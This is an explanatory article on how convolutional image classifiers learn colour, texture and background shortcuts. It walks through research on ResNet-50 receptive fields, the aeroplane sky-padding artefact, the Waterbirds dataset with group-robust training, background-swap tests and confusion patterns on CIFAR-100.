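# Colour and texture shortcuts in convolutional image classifiers

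## What a convolutional classifier computes, and what counts as a shortcut

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "container ship" or "tabby cat". Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) have done this well since the early 2010s. A CNN applies the same small filters at every position of an image and combines their responses into a label. The filters start out random, and training adjusts them over many labelled photographs so that the network gives the right label more often.

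That procedure rewards a correct label regardless of which image features the network used. A network could identify a ship by the outline of its hull or by a broad area of blue-grey with fine ripples, and either would give the right label on most photographs of ships. But very different things can have similar colours and textures. Clear sky and calm water are both blue, and a glass tower and a rippled sea both have rows of fine repeated edges. A classifier that relies on colour and texture may confuse these things or group them together. Researchers have tested this possibility in many ways, and they still disagree about how far it holds for real networks.

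### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network, is a convenient example because it is a standard subject in this research. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) described it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue.

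The first layer has 64 filters. Each one covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, multiplies every number in the patch by a weight of its own, and adds up the products. The sum is high when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, which might be a dark-to-light edge at some angle or a blob of one colour. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the operation as

f(i, j, k) = max(w_k · x(i, j), 0)

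where x(i, j) is the patch centred at position (i, j), w_k holds the weights of filter k, and the maximum turns negative sums into zero. Sliding filter k across the image produces a grid of responses, the feature map of that filter, which records where in the image its pattern occurs. In ResNet-50 the first filters move two pixels at a time, so the result is 64 maps of 112 by 112.

Later layers do the same thing to the maps of the layer before. A filter there can respond to a combination, say two edges that meet in a corner. The grid shrinks along the way, to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side, while the number of maps rises to 2,048. (He and colleagues also use "shortcut connections", links that add a layer's input to the output of a layer further on. These have nothing to do with shortcuts in the sense discussed below.)

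A response in the last grid depends on far more than a 7-by-7 patch. The region of the input that can affect it is its receptive field, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width of that region:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) × (product of the strides of all layers before l)

Here k_l is the width of the filter in layer l, and the stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step. For ResNet-50 the first layer gives 1 + 6 = 7 pixels. The pooling step that follows keeps the largest response in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood and adds 2 × 2, for a total of 11. The next group of layers has three 3-by-3 filters in sequence, each adding 2 × 4 = 8, so the field reaches 35. The remaining groups bring it to 99, 291 and 483. Araujo and colleagues also list 483 for ResNet-50, which is more than twice the width of the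 crop. AlexNet and VGG-16, two older networks, have fields of 195 and 212 pixels.

These are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a response changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the output along more paths than pixels at the rim, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In their analysis of stacked layers, the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective field grows only with its square root. In a network they trained to label street scenes pixel by pixel, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and training widened the effective field from about 100 pixels to about 150.

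After the last convolution, ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 maps over the 49 positions. Lin and colleagues introduced this step, called global average pooling, and noted that it "sums out the spatial information". It has no weights to fit, and in their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it gave 10.41% error against 11.59% for a conventional fully connected layer. The averaging leaves one number per filter, which measures how much of that filter's pattern the image contains on average. The last layer computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes as a weighted sum of these 2,048 numbers, with separate weights for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the class with the highest number is the label.

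The pooled numbers still carry information about position, mainly through which filter responds, as Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*. They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a CNN, with global average pooling as its final step, to name the cell. It was right every time on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7. This is possible because pooling averages each filter's map separately. If training produces a filter that responds only to things in the top left, the average of its map is high exactly when something is there. In a second network they shuffled the pooled numbers at random before the last layer, and accuracy at naming the cell fell to 79% on the smallest grid and 21% on the largest. Shuffling did less harm to naming the object, where accuracy on the smallest grid fell from about 83% to 74%.

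### Colour, texture and shape

Researchers call each kind of visual evidence for a label a cue, and the simplest cue is colour. A colour histogram divides the possible colours into bins and records the share of pixels in each. With eight levels each for red, green and blue, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 bins. Shuffling a photograph's pixels does not change its histogram. A CNN can easily compute something close to a histogram. A filter that responds to one colour, regardless of what surrounds it, produces a map of where that colour occurs, and average pooling over the map gives a rough measure of how much of the picture has that colour.

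Texture is a local pattern that repeats over a surface, such as fur, brickwork or ripples. A histogram misses it, since a texture depends on how neighbouring pixels relate. It does not depend on where on the surface one looks, however, so statistics that ignore position can describe it. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, built such a description out of the feature maps of a trained CNN in order to generate new textures. For each layer they computed a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of filters:

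G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. The entry for filters i and j is large when both respond strongly at the same positions.

Position drops out because k appears only as the thing summed over, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Take an image with four positions, where a filter for vertical edges responds 2, 0, 1, 0 and a filter for blue responds 1, 0, 3, 0. Their entry is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 + 0×0 = 5. Reverse the order of the positions and the responses become 0, 1, 0, 2 and 0, 3, 0, 1, which again gives 5. Now leave the edges where they were and move the blue away from them, so that the second filter responds 0, 1, 0, 3. The entry drops to 0, although the average response of each filter has not changed. A Gram matrix therefore keeps something that global average pooling of the same maps would lose, namely which patterns coincide. (It is the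 responses that change places here. Cutting up the photograph itself would also create new edges along the cuts.)

Texture by this measure has no fixed size and can include an eye or a wheel, because one "position" is a patch of a few pixels in an early layer and a large part of the image in a late one. When Gatys and colleagues applied their method to an ordinary photograph, the result kept the arrangement of things within small regions but lost the arrangement of the whole. Including later layers made these regions larger. Some information about position can also remain. A coloured box near the bottom left of one source image appeared near the bottom left of the generated images too. Gatys and colleagues traced this to feature maps that respond strongly only along the image border, and suspected that the cause was the zeros with which the network pads the edges of its maps.

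Shape also comes at two scales. Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape consists of contours and parts visible within a small region, such as the rim of a wheel. There is no sharp line between local shape and texture. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, says in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* that one can think of texture as "shape at a fine scale". This complicates experiments, because scrambling an image to destroy its global shape often leaves both texture and local shape intact, and a classifier that still labels the image correctly may be using either.

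### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the fairly exact meaning that "shortcut" has in this field. It sorts the features a decision rule might use according to which images the rule works on.

| Features the rule uses | Training images | New images from the same source | Images from changed conditions |
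|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

Researchers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set. The two sets then come from "the same source" in the technical sense that they follow the same distribution, and the test set is called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). A shortcut passes such a test, unlike a rule that has only memorised the training photographs.

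Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this by training a plain three-layer network without convolutions to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its performance fell to guessing when the experimenters broke the link between location and class, which showed that it had learned the location rule. In a footnote, they add that the design of a convolutional network would prevent this particular shortcut. That seems too strong, since the CNN in Islam and colleagues' grid experiment learned location perfectly once training rewarded it. Elsewhere in the article, Geirhos and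 colleagues say only that convolutions make location harder to use, which fits the later evidence better.

Nothing in the training pictures in that experiment marks shape as the right answer. People bring that expectation with them, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether texture is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. It is the proper cue for telling one kind of stone from another, for example. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks of this kind and found that networks pick up a different shortcut in the low-frequency part of the image, meaning its broad and gradual changes. Removing low-frequency components from training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on tests from the same source and by up to 40% under changed conditions. Şirin and colleagues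 use "shortcut" more loosely, to include features that fail even on tests from the same source, which the table above would class as overfitting. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) keeps to the older sense, a rule that predicts well under the training distribution and becomes unstable when the distribution shifts. The older sense is more useful here because it separates shortcuts from overfitting, and the two need different tests.

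Ordinary test accuracy cannot expose a shortcut because two rules can differ in accuracy only on images where they give different answers. Suppose one rule recognises cows by the animal and another by the grass, and they disagree on 2% of the images in a collection. Their expected accuracies on a random test set from that collection differ by at most two percentage points, and either rule might score higher. Enlarging the collection makes the estimate more precise, but the rules will not disagree on a larger share of images unless a higher proportion of the new photographs show cows off grass, such as on beaches. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about very large datasets, which still contain systematic links between objects and their surroundings.

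Researchers can tell the rules apart by testing on images where they disagree. Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for such a test: the images should differ clearly from the training images, there should be a well-defined right answer, and most current models should struggle. White noise would differ clearly from the training images, but it would fail the second condition because no label is correct for it. The third condition matters because researchers learn little from a test that every model passes.

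Two classifiers with equal accuracy can make quite different mistakes, and a confusion matrix shows the difference. It is a table of how often images of each true class receive each predicted label. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (van Dyck and Gruber, 2020) used confusion matrices to compare people with three CNNs on seven classes of apes, monkeys and lemurs, with some images distorted in shape or colour. The study subtracted one group's matrix from the other's to find the cells where they differed. It also correlated the errors and found that they were independent between people and networks. A confusion matrix doesn't show why a mistake occurred. If a classifier often labels lakes as sky, the reason may be their shared colour, or it may be that photographs of lakes contain a good deal of sky.

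### An invented example: sky, water and a glass tower

An example with invented numbers shows how pooling could give unlike things similar representations. The example CNN has three filters in its last layer instead of 2,048. One responds to blue-grey areas, one to fine repeated edges and one to a roofline. Global average pooling turns each image into a list of three numbers. The "length" of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers.

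| Image | Blue-grey area | Fine repeated edges | Roofline | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.901 |
| Open water | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.783 |
| Glass skyscraper | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.728 |
| Brick house | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.520 |

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two such lists are. One multiplies them entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the sum by the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when no position is nonzero in both.

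- Skyscraper and water: (0.6×0.7 + 0.4×0.35 + 0.1×0) / (0.728 × 0.783) = 0.56 / 0.570 = 0.98
- Sky and water: (0.9×0.7 + 0.05×0.35 + 0×0) / (0.901 × 0.783) = 0.6475 / 0.705 = 0.92
- Skyscraper and house: (0.6×0.1 + 0.4×0.5 + 0.1×0.1) / (0.728 × 0.520) = 0.27 / 0.379 = 0.71

The skyscraper comes out closer to open water than to the other building. The roofline is the only feature that the two buildings share and the water lacks, and it contributes just 0.01 to a sum of 0.27, because it crosses only a few positions and the average is taken over the whole image. The same is true of photographs in general, according to the Quanta article: pixels that carry texture far outnumber those on an object's boundary.

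A similarity of 0.98 does not force a mistake, however, because the last layer of a CNN has its own weights for each class and can weight the three numbers unequally. If the class "building" has weights of 0, 0 and 10, both buildings score 1 while sky and water score 0. Multiplying the roofline column by ten before comparing also helps, lowering the similarity of skyscraper and water to 0.58 and raising that of skyscraper and house to 0.91. The three numbers therefore contain enough information to separate the skyscraper from water, but whether a network uses it depends on what training rewarded. If the area of blue-grey already sorts most training images correctly, the network gains little from using the roofline.

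The example also leaves out most of what depth adds to a network. Its first two filters are purely local, whereas the late filters in ResNet-50 have receptive fields as large as the image, so one of them could respond to a tall block with sky on either side. The average of that filter's map would preserve information about layout through the pooling step, much as location was preserved in the grid experiment. However, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field can be much smaller than the theoretical one. Commenting on the early experiments, Kriegeskorte said that the architecture allows networks to combine local features into global shape, but that this "doesn't automatically happen" when they are trained on standard images. Researchers therefore have to measure a trained network to find out whether it resembles the table as it stands or the version with the roofline multiplied by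 ten.

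## Aeroplanes, ships and birds recognised by sky and water

Most photographs of aeroplanes in flight show a lot of sky, and most photographs of ships show water, so the background helps predict the label. Several research groups have measured how much CNNs rely on it, with mixed results. One network's aeroplane classifier responded to plain blue areas, but the same network recognised boats mainly by the boat itself.

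### Blue borders and the aeroplane score

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a CNN that had first learned ImageNet and then received further training on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 classes of object. One photograph can contain several of these classes, so the network gives each class a separate score. Aeroplanes were its second-best class, with an average precision of 88%. (Average precision measures how well the scores rank images that contain the object above images that do not.)

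A class score does not reveal which part of the picture produced it, so Lapuschkin and colleagues computed relevance maps, which divide the score among the pixels. The calculation starts at the score and works backwards one layer at a time. The relevance of each unit goes back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If unit j has a relevance of 10 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get 7.5 and 2.5. The total stays the same at every layer, so the values of all the pixels add up to the class score. (For this CNN they used a version of the rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.)

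Nobody can study thousands of relevance maps closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank each map to 20 by 20 cells and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. For one small group of aeroplane images, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. They had missed this pattern when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye.

Those edges were added when the photographs were prepared for the network, which accepts only square images. Each photograph was scaled to 256 pixels on its longer side, and the missing rows or columns were filled by repeating the outermost pixels. A 3:2 photograph becomes 256 by 171 pixels, which leaves 85 rows to fill. If the padding is split between top and bottom and the network then takes the central 227 by 227 pixels, about a quarter of its input is padding. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, most of that padding is smooth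 blue.

A relevance map shows where the evidence lies, but not which property of the pixels matters. To find out, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in other ways and recorded the change in the aeroplane score. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it, or filled the gap with random noise, a random flat colour, or a sky blue taken from a test image. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score compared with repeating the border pixels, and noise lowered it most. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping did, and much less than a random flat colour did. In two examples they show in detail, sky blue raised the score slightly, although it did not match the real sky in the picture.

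Lapuschkin and colleagues then ran the same test on photographs without aeroplanes. Flat padding in a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score by a comparatively large amount, whereas noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. Flat padding had a stronger effect on the roughly 3,800 landscape-format pictures, padded at the top and bottom, than on the roughly 900 portrait-format pictures, padded at the sides. The researchers find this plausible, because a photographer who tilts the camera up at an aeroplane leaves rooftops and other things near the ground out of the picture.

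So both smoothness and colour affected the score. But a picture of a cat can get a higher aeroplane score without the network labelling the cat an aeroplane. The border seems to have been a secondary cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that, for aeroplanes, the CNN's average relevance outside the object's bounding box was low relative to the average inside it. They reasonably warn that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false alarms, but their padding tests do not show whether it would.

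The network did better with boats. Its relevance maps followed hulls and sails, and in a photograph of a shipwreck on land it still found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck. For comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested Fisher vectors, an older method without a CNN, which did recognise boats by water. It summarises small patterns of light and dark over large areas of the picture. In almost all images its evidence for "boat" came from the water, and it often counted the boats as evidence against the class because they covered the water. It labelled the shipwreck an aeroplane. The method computes its patterns from a greyscale copy of the image, so it must have recognised water without using hue.

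The two classifiers' average precision for boats was 71% and 77%, which barely reflects how differently they worked. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that the CNN relied less on water because it was pretrained on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied than PASCAL VOC. If they are right, a CNN trained from scratch on a small dataset might rely on water much more.

### Aeroplanes labelled as birds and ships

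CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in six classes of animals and four of vehicles. The classes include aeroplanes, ships and birds, so the dataset can be used to test directly whether networks confuse things that appear against blue. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) published an early confusion matrix for it in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*. They averaged the answers of eight CNNs and reached an error of 11.21%, compared with the previous best of 18.5%. Cats and dogs accounted for 15% of the mistakes. The networks almost never confused animals with vehicles, except birds with aeroplanes.

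In that exception, the networks confuse two very different things, birds and aeroplanes, and Cireşan and colleagues note that people can easily tell apart almost all the images that the networks got wrong. They call the confusion natural without giving a reason. The sky in the images could explain it, but so could the wings that birds and aeroplanes share. Ships would have been a better test of the background explanation because their outline is less like an aeroplane's, but the paper's discussion of the matrix does not mention them.

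Ships appear in the results of *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), in which Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber tested whether a trained network has separate weights for separate jobs. They left the network's weights fixed and learned a mask, a list of switches that each keep or remove one weight. Training rewarded correct answers and penalised keeping weights, so that weights the task did not need were removed. To find the weights that only aeroplanes need, they trained a mask on CIFAR-10 without the aeroplanes. In the last layer, they kept the weights that the full ten-class task requires, so "aeroplane" remained a possible answer.

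Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small CNN and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a deeper network of the same family as ResNet-50, while accuracy on other classes fell little. Csordás and colleagues then subtracted the confusion matrix of the full network from that of the masked one to see how the masked network relabelled the affected images. It misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships. The differences looked similar in every network they tried, which suggests that the pattern comes more from the images than from a particular architecture.

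Csordás and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is the blue background that the three classes share. This is a conjecture, since they did not change any backgrounds. Ships and aeroplanes are also both long, smooth, manufactured objects, often white or grey. For the similar confusion between cars and trucks, Csordás and colleagues mention shared parts such as tyres as well as the shared road background. The training images for the mask included no aeroplanes, so nothing discouraged the masked network from assigning aeroplanes to whichever class was closest by any feature.

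A simple check of the conjecture would be to sort the aeroplane images by background and count the mistakes in each group. If blue is the reason, the masked network should misclassify aeroplanes as birds and ships far more often against a blue sky than under a grey sky or on a runway. That would still be weak evidence, since parked aeroplanes also differ from flying ones in viewing angle and size. Proper confirmation would require editing images to place the same aeroplane on blue, grey and green backgrounds. The network should then answer "bird" or "ship" less often on the grey and green backgrounds than on the blue one.

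### Waterbirds and group-robust training

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, now a standard test for background shortcuts, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted birds from a collection of bird photographs onto backgrounds from a collection of places, and reduced the task to two labels, waterbird and landbird. Each background shows either water or land, so the combinations of label and background form four groups.

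By design, most waterbirds in the training set appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land. A network could therefore classify nearly all of the training images correctly from the background alone, but it would then fail on the two groups where bird and background don't match. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues report accuracy on the worst of the four groups as well as the average.

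They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on these images in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in the worst group. As in the example of the cows and the grass, the average stays high because the rare groups hardly count towards it.

The average also depends on the assumed mix of groups, and *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that this mix differs between the Waterbirds training and test sets. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a network trained in the ordinary way reached 98.1% with the groups weighted as in training, 88.1% with all four groups weighted equally, and 70.7% in the worst group. That worst-group figure is more than ten points above the 60.0% of Sagawa and colleagues, so small differences between methods on this dataset deserve some caution.

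Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. With L_g for the average loss in group g and p_g for that group's share of the training images, the quantity to minimise is Σ_g p_g L_g. Waterbirds on land enter this sum with a weight of about 0.012. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

max_g L_g

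Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives every group of images a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training goes on, and scales each change to the network by the weight of the image's group. It requires someone to record the background of every training image, but the network does not need this information after training.

The new objective makes little difference by itself, because a large network can fit every training image perfectly. With ordinary training, the ResNet-50 classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and the worst loss was already close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also prevented a perfect fit, either by strongly penalising large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent.

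| Training of the ResNet-50 | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

Under the usual settings, group DRO scored 17 points higher than ordinary training in the worst group on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group on Sagawa and colleagues' dataset of faces. They describe group DRO under these settings as no better than ordinary training, which is true for the faces but not for Waterbirds.

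The ordinary network with early stopping shows the clearest background shortcut in these results. It was right on 94% of images overall and on fewer than 7% in its worst group, which is close to what a rule that ignored the bird would achieve. The further training that produced the 60.0% figure evidently taught the network something about birds, but it must also have memorised some of the rare training images, since it got all of them right and did much worse on new ones.

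A final adjustment helped the small groups further. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant that they tuned. For 56 images 1/√n_g is 0.13, and for 1,000 images it is 0.03, so the method treats small groups as worse than their training loss suggests. With the strong penalty on weights, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% while the average fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. In a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% in the worst group. Simply drawing training images from all four groups equally often reached 88.0%, so most of the gain came from giving the rare combinations more weight. (Retraining only the last layer on better balanced images is a later variant of this idea.)

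The same architecture can therefore score below 7% or above 90% in its worst group, depending on how it is trained. In these experiments, the dependence on water and land came largely from the training images and the objective, and convolution did not make it inevitable. It is less clear whether the improved networks can recognise birds wherever they appear. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of species within the rare group. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, and one that had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data dropped by about 34.7%. Networks trained with such methods may have learned to handle particular species on unusual backgrounds rather than to ignore the background.

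### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs

Waterbirds shows that a CNN will use a background that predicts the label, but Sagawa and colleagues built that link into the data themselves. *Noise or Signal* (2020) examines how much a network relies on the links in ordinary photographs, using ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

In some of the test sets the object is missing and only the background remains. Models could still label such images correctly more often than chance would allow, so the backgrounds contain usable information. That does not prove that a model uses this information when the object is also present. For this, *Noise or Signal* compares two sets of composite images. In Mixed-Same, each object stands on a background from an image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class and carries no information about the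 right label. The difference is the background gap:

BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Mixed-Same is a more sensible baseline than the original photographs because pasting an object onto another background leaves traces, such as hard edges and mismatched lighting, that could lower accuracy regardless of what the background shows. Both sets contain these traces, so their effects should largely cancel out. *Noise or Signal* reports that models make mistakes because of the background, especially when it comes from a different class than the object.

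The BG-Gap averages over all random backgrounds, from the slightly unsuitable to the absurd. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) separated these cases. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with generated background under human supervision, which produced 1,137 empty scenes. They then pasted in objects from 918 classes, ordered by how far each object's class is from the class of the original object. A scene that once contained a jacamar, a tropical bird, might receive another bird at one end of the scale and something unrelated at the other.

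The distance between two classes was calculated from the last layers of trained classifiers. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two classes' lists of weights, with results combined from ten networks, five of them CNNs. Two classes are close if the networks use similar features to recognise both.

They tested 35 models, including CNNs, vision transformers, and models trained on images with text. Accuracy fell in all 35, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and the most distant pairings. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position. So CNNs rely on backgrounds, but this isn't peculiar to them.

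The object still mattered more than the background. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower on plain black, white or noise backgrounds than on the original photographs. When the object was missing, six representative models, two of them CNNs, named its class in 13.3% of cases on average. This is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but far below their accuracy with the object alone. With five guesses allowed, the best models reached about 40% on scenes without the object, and the CNNs were among the lower scorers. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the right one, nearly nine times as many as in a random comparison.

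Bersch and colleagues also found that nature scenes caused most of the interference, whereas in scenes with human surroundings accuracy more often rose with distance. They suggest that nature scenes look more alike and so create a stronger expectation of what belongs there. When they instead measured distance by the classes' place in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, the results followed a different curve. The decline therefore reflects how similar the classes look to a classifier, which need not match how close they are in meaning. It also appeared on scales built from independently trained networks, which weakens the objection that a scale derived from classifiers will naturally predict how classifiers behave.

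### Blue, sky or wings

When a network labels an aeroplane as a ship, it may be responding to the blue of the background alone, or it may be recognising the background as sky or water from ripples, clouds or a horizon. The error may instead arise because the aeroplane's outline resembles that of a ship. The network would respond differently to edits of the image under each explanation.

| Edit to the image | Blue is the cause | Recognised sky or water is the cause | Outline is the cause |
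|---|---|---|---|
| Tint the sky orange, keep its clouds and brightness | mistake disappears | mistake remains | mistake remains |
| Replace the sky with a blue wall | mistake remains | mistake disappears | mistake remains |
| Place the aeroplane on plain grey | mistake disappears | mistake disappears | mistake remains |
| Remove the aeroplane and fill the gap with sky | mistake remains | mistake remains | mistake disappears |

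Cutting an object out along its edge leaves a hole of the same shape, which a network might recognise. Cutting out a rectangle instead, or filling the hole, avoids this.

Waterbirds and the background swaps cannot separate the first two explanations, because exchanging water for land changes colour, texture and content together. They do show that something about the background matters independently of the object's outline, since the same kinds of object become harder to recognise when the background changes. The padding experiment comes closest to isolating colour. A flat blue strip has no clouds or horizon, yet the aeroplane score was higher with it than with a flat strip of a random colour. But a clear sky is also flat and blue, so a network that had learned to recognise sky would probably respond to the strip too.

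In that case the two explanations partly overlap, because a network may recognise sky partly by its blue colour. They can be told apart only where the network uses something besides colour, as the greyscale Fisher-vector method must have done with water. None of these experiments tinted a natural background while keeping its content, so the claim that CNNs confuse aeroplanes and ships because both appear against blue is plausible but unconfirmed. Classes that are themselves scenes, such as sea and plain in CIFAR-100, allow a simpler test because they have no separate foreground object that could explain the mistake.

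## Scene classes confused or grouped by appearance

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, some of which are whole scenes, such as "sea", "cloud" and "forest". The dataset also groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five. Sea, cloud and forest are in "large natural outdoor scenes", while "skyscraper" is in "large man-made outdoor things", with "road", "bridge", "house" and "castle". A network that relied on colour and texture might confuse classes across these two groups, for instance by labelling a glass skyscraper as sea.

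Several studies have compared CNN errors on CIFAR-100 with how similar the classes are in appearance or meaning. None of them gives a confusion rate for skyscrapers and open water, and neither does an experiment on photographs from Places, a large collection of scenes, so the pair is only an illustration.

Such a rate would be easy to obtain but hard to interpret, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a network labelled 70 skyscrapers correctly and spread its 30 mistakes evenly over the other 99 classes, each wrong class would receive 0.3 images on average. Two skyscrapers labelled as sea would be well above that average, but the 95% confidence interval around a rate of 2% runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which includes 0.3%. Training more networks would average out the randomness of training, but the test set would still contain only 100 skyscrapers. It therefore makes sense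 to look for a pattern across all pairs of classes.

### Similarity in meaning and in appearance

Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, scored every pair of CIFAR-100 classes for similarity in meaning and in appearance. They checked how well each score predicted the confusions of five ResNet-32 networks, which are smaller relatives of ResNet-50.

Five formulas based on WordNet measured similarity in meaning. The simplest counts the steps on the shortest path between two words in the hierarchy. The five formulas gave similar results, with an average correlation of 0.89.

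Brust and Denzler used four measures to compare the appearance of classes. The first two average the squared and the absolute differences between pixels at the same position. The third, structural similarity, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth is the distance between GIST descriptors, which summarise the main edge directions in each part of a picture. To score a pair of classes, they compared every test image of one class with every test image of the other (10,000 comparisons) and averaged the results.

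They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put all the pairs in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Confusions had a correlation of 0.39 with similarity in meaning and 0.21 with similarity in appearance.

These correlations arise partly because the pairs include each class paired with itself. Networks usually answer correctly, so those pairs have the highest "confusion". Brust and Denzler therefore added a baseline that records only whether two classes are the same, and its correlation with the confusions was also 0.21. Similarity in appearance, as they measured it, did no better than this baseline, while similarity in meaning did clearly better, at 0.39. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs are identical, and a rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that they account for only about 0.04 of the 0.39.

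This does not show that the networks ignored colour and texture, because none of the four measures captures either in the sense used here. Pixel differences depend entirely on position, which a colour histogram and a Gram matrix ignore. Two photographs of the same rippled water can differ greatly by this measure if the ripples do not line up, and Brust and Denzler note that shifting an image by one pixel changes its distance to all the others. Their visual measures also agreed poorly with one another. The average correlation was 0.17 when the confusions are counted as a fifth measure. A noisy measure of appearance would predict confusions badly even if appearance caused all of them.

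In the three pairs of classes where meaning and appearance disagreed most, one class was "forest" and the other was an animal that people often photograph in front of trees. Brust and Denzler suspect that the low similarity in meaning comes from reducing a whole image to one noun. "Deer" and "forest" are far apart in WordNet, but a full description of a deer standing among trees would be close to a description of a forest. A network that labels such a picture "forest" may have recognised the trees correctly.

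More recent work confirms that errors partly depend on how similar classes are in meaning. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, tracked six networks, including ordinary CNNs and vision transformers, through 400 passes over the training images. For each wrong answer, they ranked all the classes by their WordNet similarity to the right one and converted the answer's position in the ranking into a score. The score is close to 1 if the answer is a near neighbour of the right class and about 0.5 if wrong answers are random.

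On Mini-ImageNet, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, the score for wrong answers ended at about 0.75, which means the average wrong answer was about a quarter of the way down the ranking. On CIFAR-100 the scores were slightly higher. They rose quickly at the start of training, peaked and then declined a little. Filus and Żarski suggest that the networks had by then learned the easy images, and that the remaining mistakes involved unusual or mislabelled ones. One late example shows a dog hidden in a box, and another shows an ant that takes up very little of the picture.

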